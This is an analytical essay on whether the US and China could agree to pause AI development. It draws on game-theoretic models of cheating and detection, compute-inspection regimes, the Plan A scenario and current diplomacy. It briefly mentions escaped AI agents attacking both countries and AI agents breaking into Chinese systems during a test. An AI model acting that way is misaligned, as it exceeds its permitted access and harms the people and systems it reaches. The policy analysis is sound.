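Neither of these models allows for a state that promises to pause and then cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a simple example of when a state would gain by cheating. In its example, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rival detects a breach quickly, the cheating state has about an even chance of winning if the race avoids catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that chance to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.28 and becomes the better choice.

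Gan adds the cost of inspections in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, a leading and a following country both stop capability research but continue safety research, and either can secretly restart capability research. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They share control equally unless one resumes capability research undetected. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Two countries that pause therefore each get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

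| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that catches its rival cheating has to be willing to respond. With these payoffs it is, because it gets 1.0 from restarting its own program and 0.6 from waiting. If it thought a two-sided race was much more dangerous, it would prefer to wait, and its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

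Let q be the chance of catching a breach in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$1.0\,q+3.2\,(1-q)\le 2.5, \quad\text{or}\quad q\ge 0.32$$

Inspectors need to catch only about one breach in three, because a country caught cheating loses so much. The two countries have to monitor each other more intensively when the **response window** is shorter. This window is the time one country has to act before the other's breach becomes decisive. For a breach by the follower, Gan sets it equal to the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start of the pause.

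Monitoring also has to lower each country's payoff by less than cooperation raises it. In Gan's example, monitoring with a 12-month window lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get from racing. If the window is shorter than 6.9 months, monitoring takes away more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, so neither would agree to it.

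Catching one breach in three is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but if a government miscalculated and broke the agreement, two in three breaches would go undetected. To catch nine in ten within 12 months, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either would pay for.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

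Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. After two years, a country that breaks the agreement has 16 times as many chips as at the start, and its own research runs four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's models have improved. It falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, the last date at which cooperation is possible in Gan's example.

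| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | Never |

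Equal safety research makes the pause less likely to end in catastrophe, so each country gains more by keeping to it. The pause in the example ends after 36 months. By 31.8 months, a country that started cheating would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so that date isn't a breaking point.

Gan assumes all the payoffs and costs, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates depend heavily on these assumptions. If the governments put the danger of a full-speed project at 75 percent, as Gan does elsewhere, cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, neither country would respond to a breach because a race would be too dangerous. If they put the danger at 25 percent, cooperation would be worth less to them and would fail almost immediately.

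An American lead makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it could also make China less willing to accept one. If the United States would win 60 percent of control in a race instead of half, and kept that share in a pause, China would have less to gain from pausing, and the last date would fall to month 2.9. The United States might have to offer China something else, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits of American AI, but giving China more chips would shorten the response window.

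A limit on total compute would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking. In Gan's equations, that time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows, so it would stay the same if neither country added chips. Such a freeze would be expensive, since the same chips serve customers. A cheaper alternative would be to let the countries buy more chips but put nearly all of them under inspection. In Gan's model, a country that cheats can use its whole research program. A secret project with only 1 percent of the chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed, under Gan's assumption about compute.

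### What inspectors could check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines such an inspection regime in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. His plan follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the compute used in any training run.

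| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check it | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Watch the few factories that make them and the suppliers of key parts | New factories or a simpler way to make chips |
| Existing chips | Gather large clusters into registered data centers and count them | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles, military sites |
| Large training runs | Monitor what the chips are doing, or switch them off and inspect them | Tampering, or training spread across many small clusters |
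| Research into better methods | Track leading researchers and interview them regularly | Secret state programs, or AI that does the research |
| Dangerous models that already exist | Monitor the chips that could run them | Hidden copies |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track because even an honest government would have to prove that it had no secret stockpile, and it might refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a military data center. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out the security risk of such inspections, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason why arms control is rare.

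Better methods weaken any limit on training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over the 18.9 months of Gan's main example, it would fall by a factor of about 6 at the low end and more than 600 at the high end. A limit that was safe at the start could be far too loose by the end. Stopping research would slow this, but it would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't see researchers' ideas and a useful idea may fit in a short message.

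The rate of self-improvement is harder still to check. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. An inspector who could tell training apart from ordinary use would still miss a finished model that was designing its successor, because that counts as ordinary use. Amodei proposes a wait before each new model helps build the next, which would be difficult to enforce in China for the same reason. Inspectors would have to know which model each research team was using and for what. Barnett suggests monitoring chips to detect AI research or allowing them to run only approved models, but he thinks this would be much harder than preventing the training of dangerous models.

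A country also could not undo a mistake by deleting the model. The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a rival could never be sure that every copy was gone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore honestly disagree about which was ahead.

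An agreement should therefore set limits on things inspectors can measure, with enough margin to account for what they can't. Barnett wants governments to prepare early, while most computing power is still in a few large data centers. That advice is useful even to governments that only want to slow AI down, because a slowdown would need much the same monitoring as a complete halt.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve more slowly until 2035, when it equals top human experts, then pause development until 2040. *AI 2040* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 without the agreement.

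Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes joint regulation as central to the plan. In the scenario, both countries control the supply of chips and send all new ones to data centers that each side can audit. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and the developers publish their methods. Data centers that serve customers can keep their work private.

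Plan A's pause would last about three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example. Audits would partly address this problem, since they would leave a cheating country with few chips. Publishing research makes hidden work easier to notice, but it also helps the follower catch up, and Gan finds that rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond to a breach. Plan A therefore depends more on auditing nearly all the chips than on either country's lead.

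Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. He reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. They call Plan A a recommendation, so low odds don't refute it. But Friedman's objection is fair, because knowing how to inspect data centers doesn't give Xi or Trump a reason to allow inspections.

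### Smaller agreements

Governments could start with the kind of limited agreement that Amodei would accept without strong verification. It would need less trust because a country would gain less by secretly breaking it. If a secret breach were worth 2.6 instead of 3.2 in Gan's payoffs and the other values stayed the same, the share of breaches that inspectors would have to catch in time would fall from 32 percent to about 6 percent. The two countries might agree to exchange warnings about escaped AI agents, since neither would gain much by keeping quiet about an agent that was attacking both. They might also agree to share tests for biological weapons risks. Neither agreement would slow AI development, but both could give officials practice in checking each other's claims.

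### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China took a small first official step after Trump's summit with Xi. On September 25, 2026, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

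The incident channel could matter in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could explain quickly. But the channel does not limit chips, training or self-improvement, or include inspections.

Beijing has responded coolly to pacing. Chinese state media call it containment, which is understandable because Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Trump makes the opposite charge, so each government can tell its public that a slowdown is the other side's trick. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss an offer that bound American companies as tightly as Chinese ones.

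### Promising restraint while companies race

The American government can't yet offer to limit the pace of AI development, because no law lets it set that pace for its own companies. A president could promise to share warnings or tests, but a promise to limit training would depend on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI keeping the limit voluntarily while each feared that another would not. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the limit in a given year, the chance that at least one would break it that year would be about 23 percent.

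If a US company broke the agreement, Chinese inspectors who found the breach might not believe that the company had acted alone. The US government might not know about the breach, since OpenAI itself wasn't monitoring all its training runs before the Hugging Face attack. China would face the same problem with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating each country as a single player leaves out these domestic contests. They also mention elections, which matter for a long pause. An American promise made in 2029 would have to survive at least two presidential elections before Plan A's restart in 2040, and a company that wanted to race could support a candidate who promised to withdraw.

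In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well. The usual objection is that the United States would lose bargaining power, because China would have no reason to offer anything in return for restraint it already had. Congress could address much of that objection by having the limits loosen if China doesn't adopt similar ones within, say, a year. The United States would probably still be ahead after a moderate slowdown of that length.

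A domestic law would also produce the evidence that an agreement needs. Evaluators who already knew about each American company's planned training runs could give inspectors records to compare with their chip counts. Without such a law, American negotiators would be asking China to accept inspections that American companies could still refuse.
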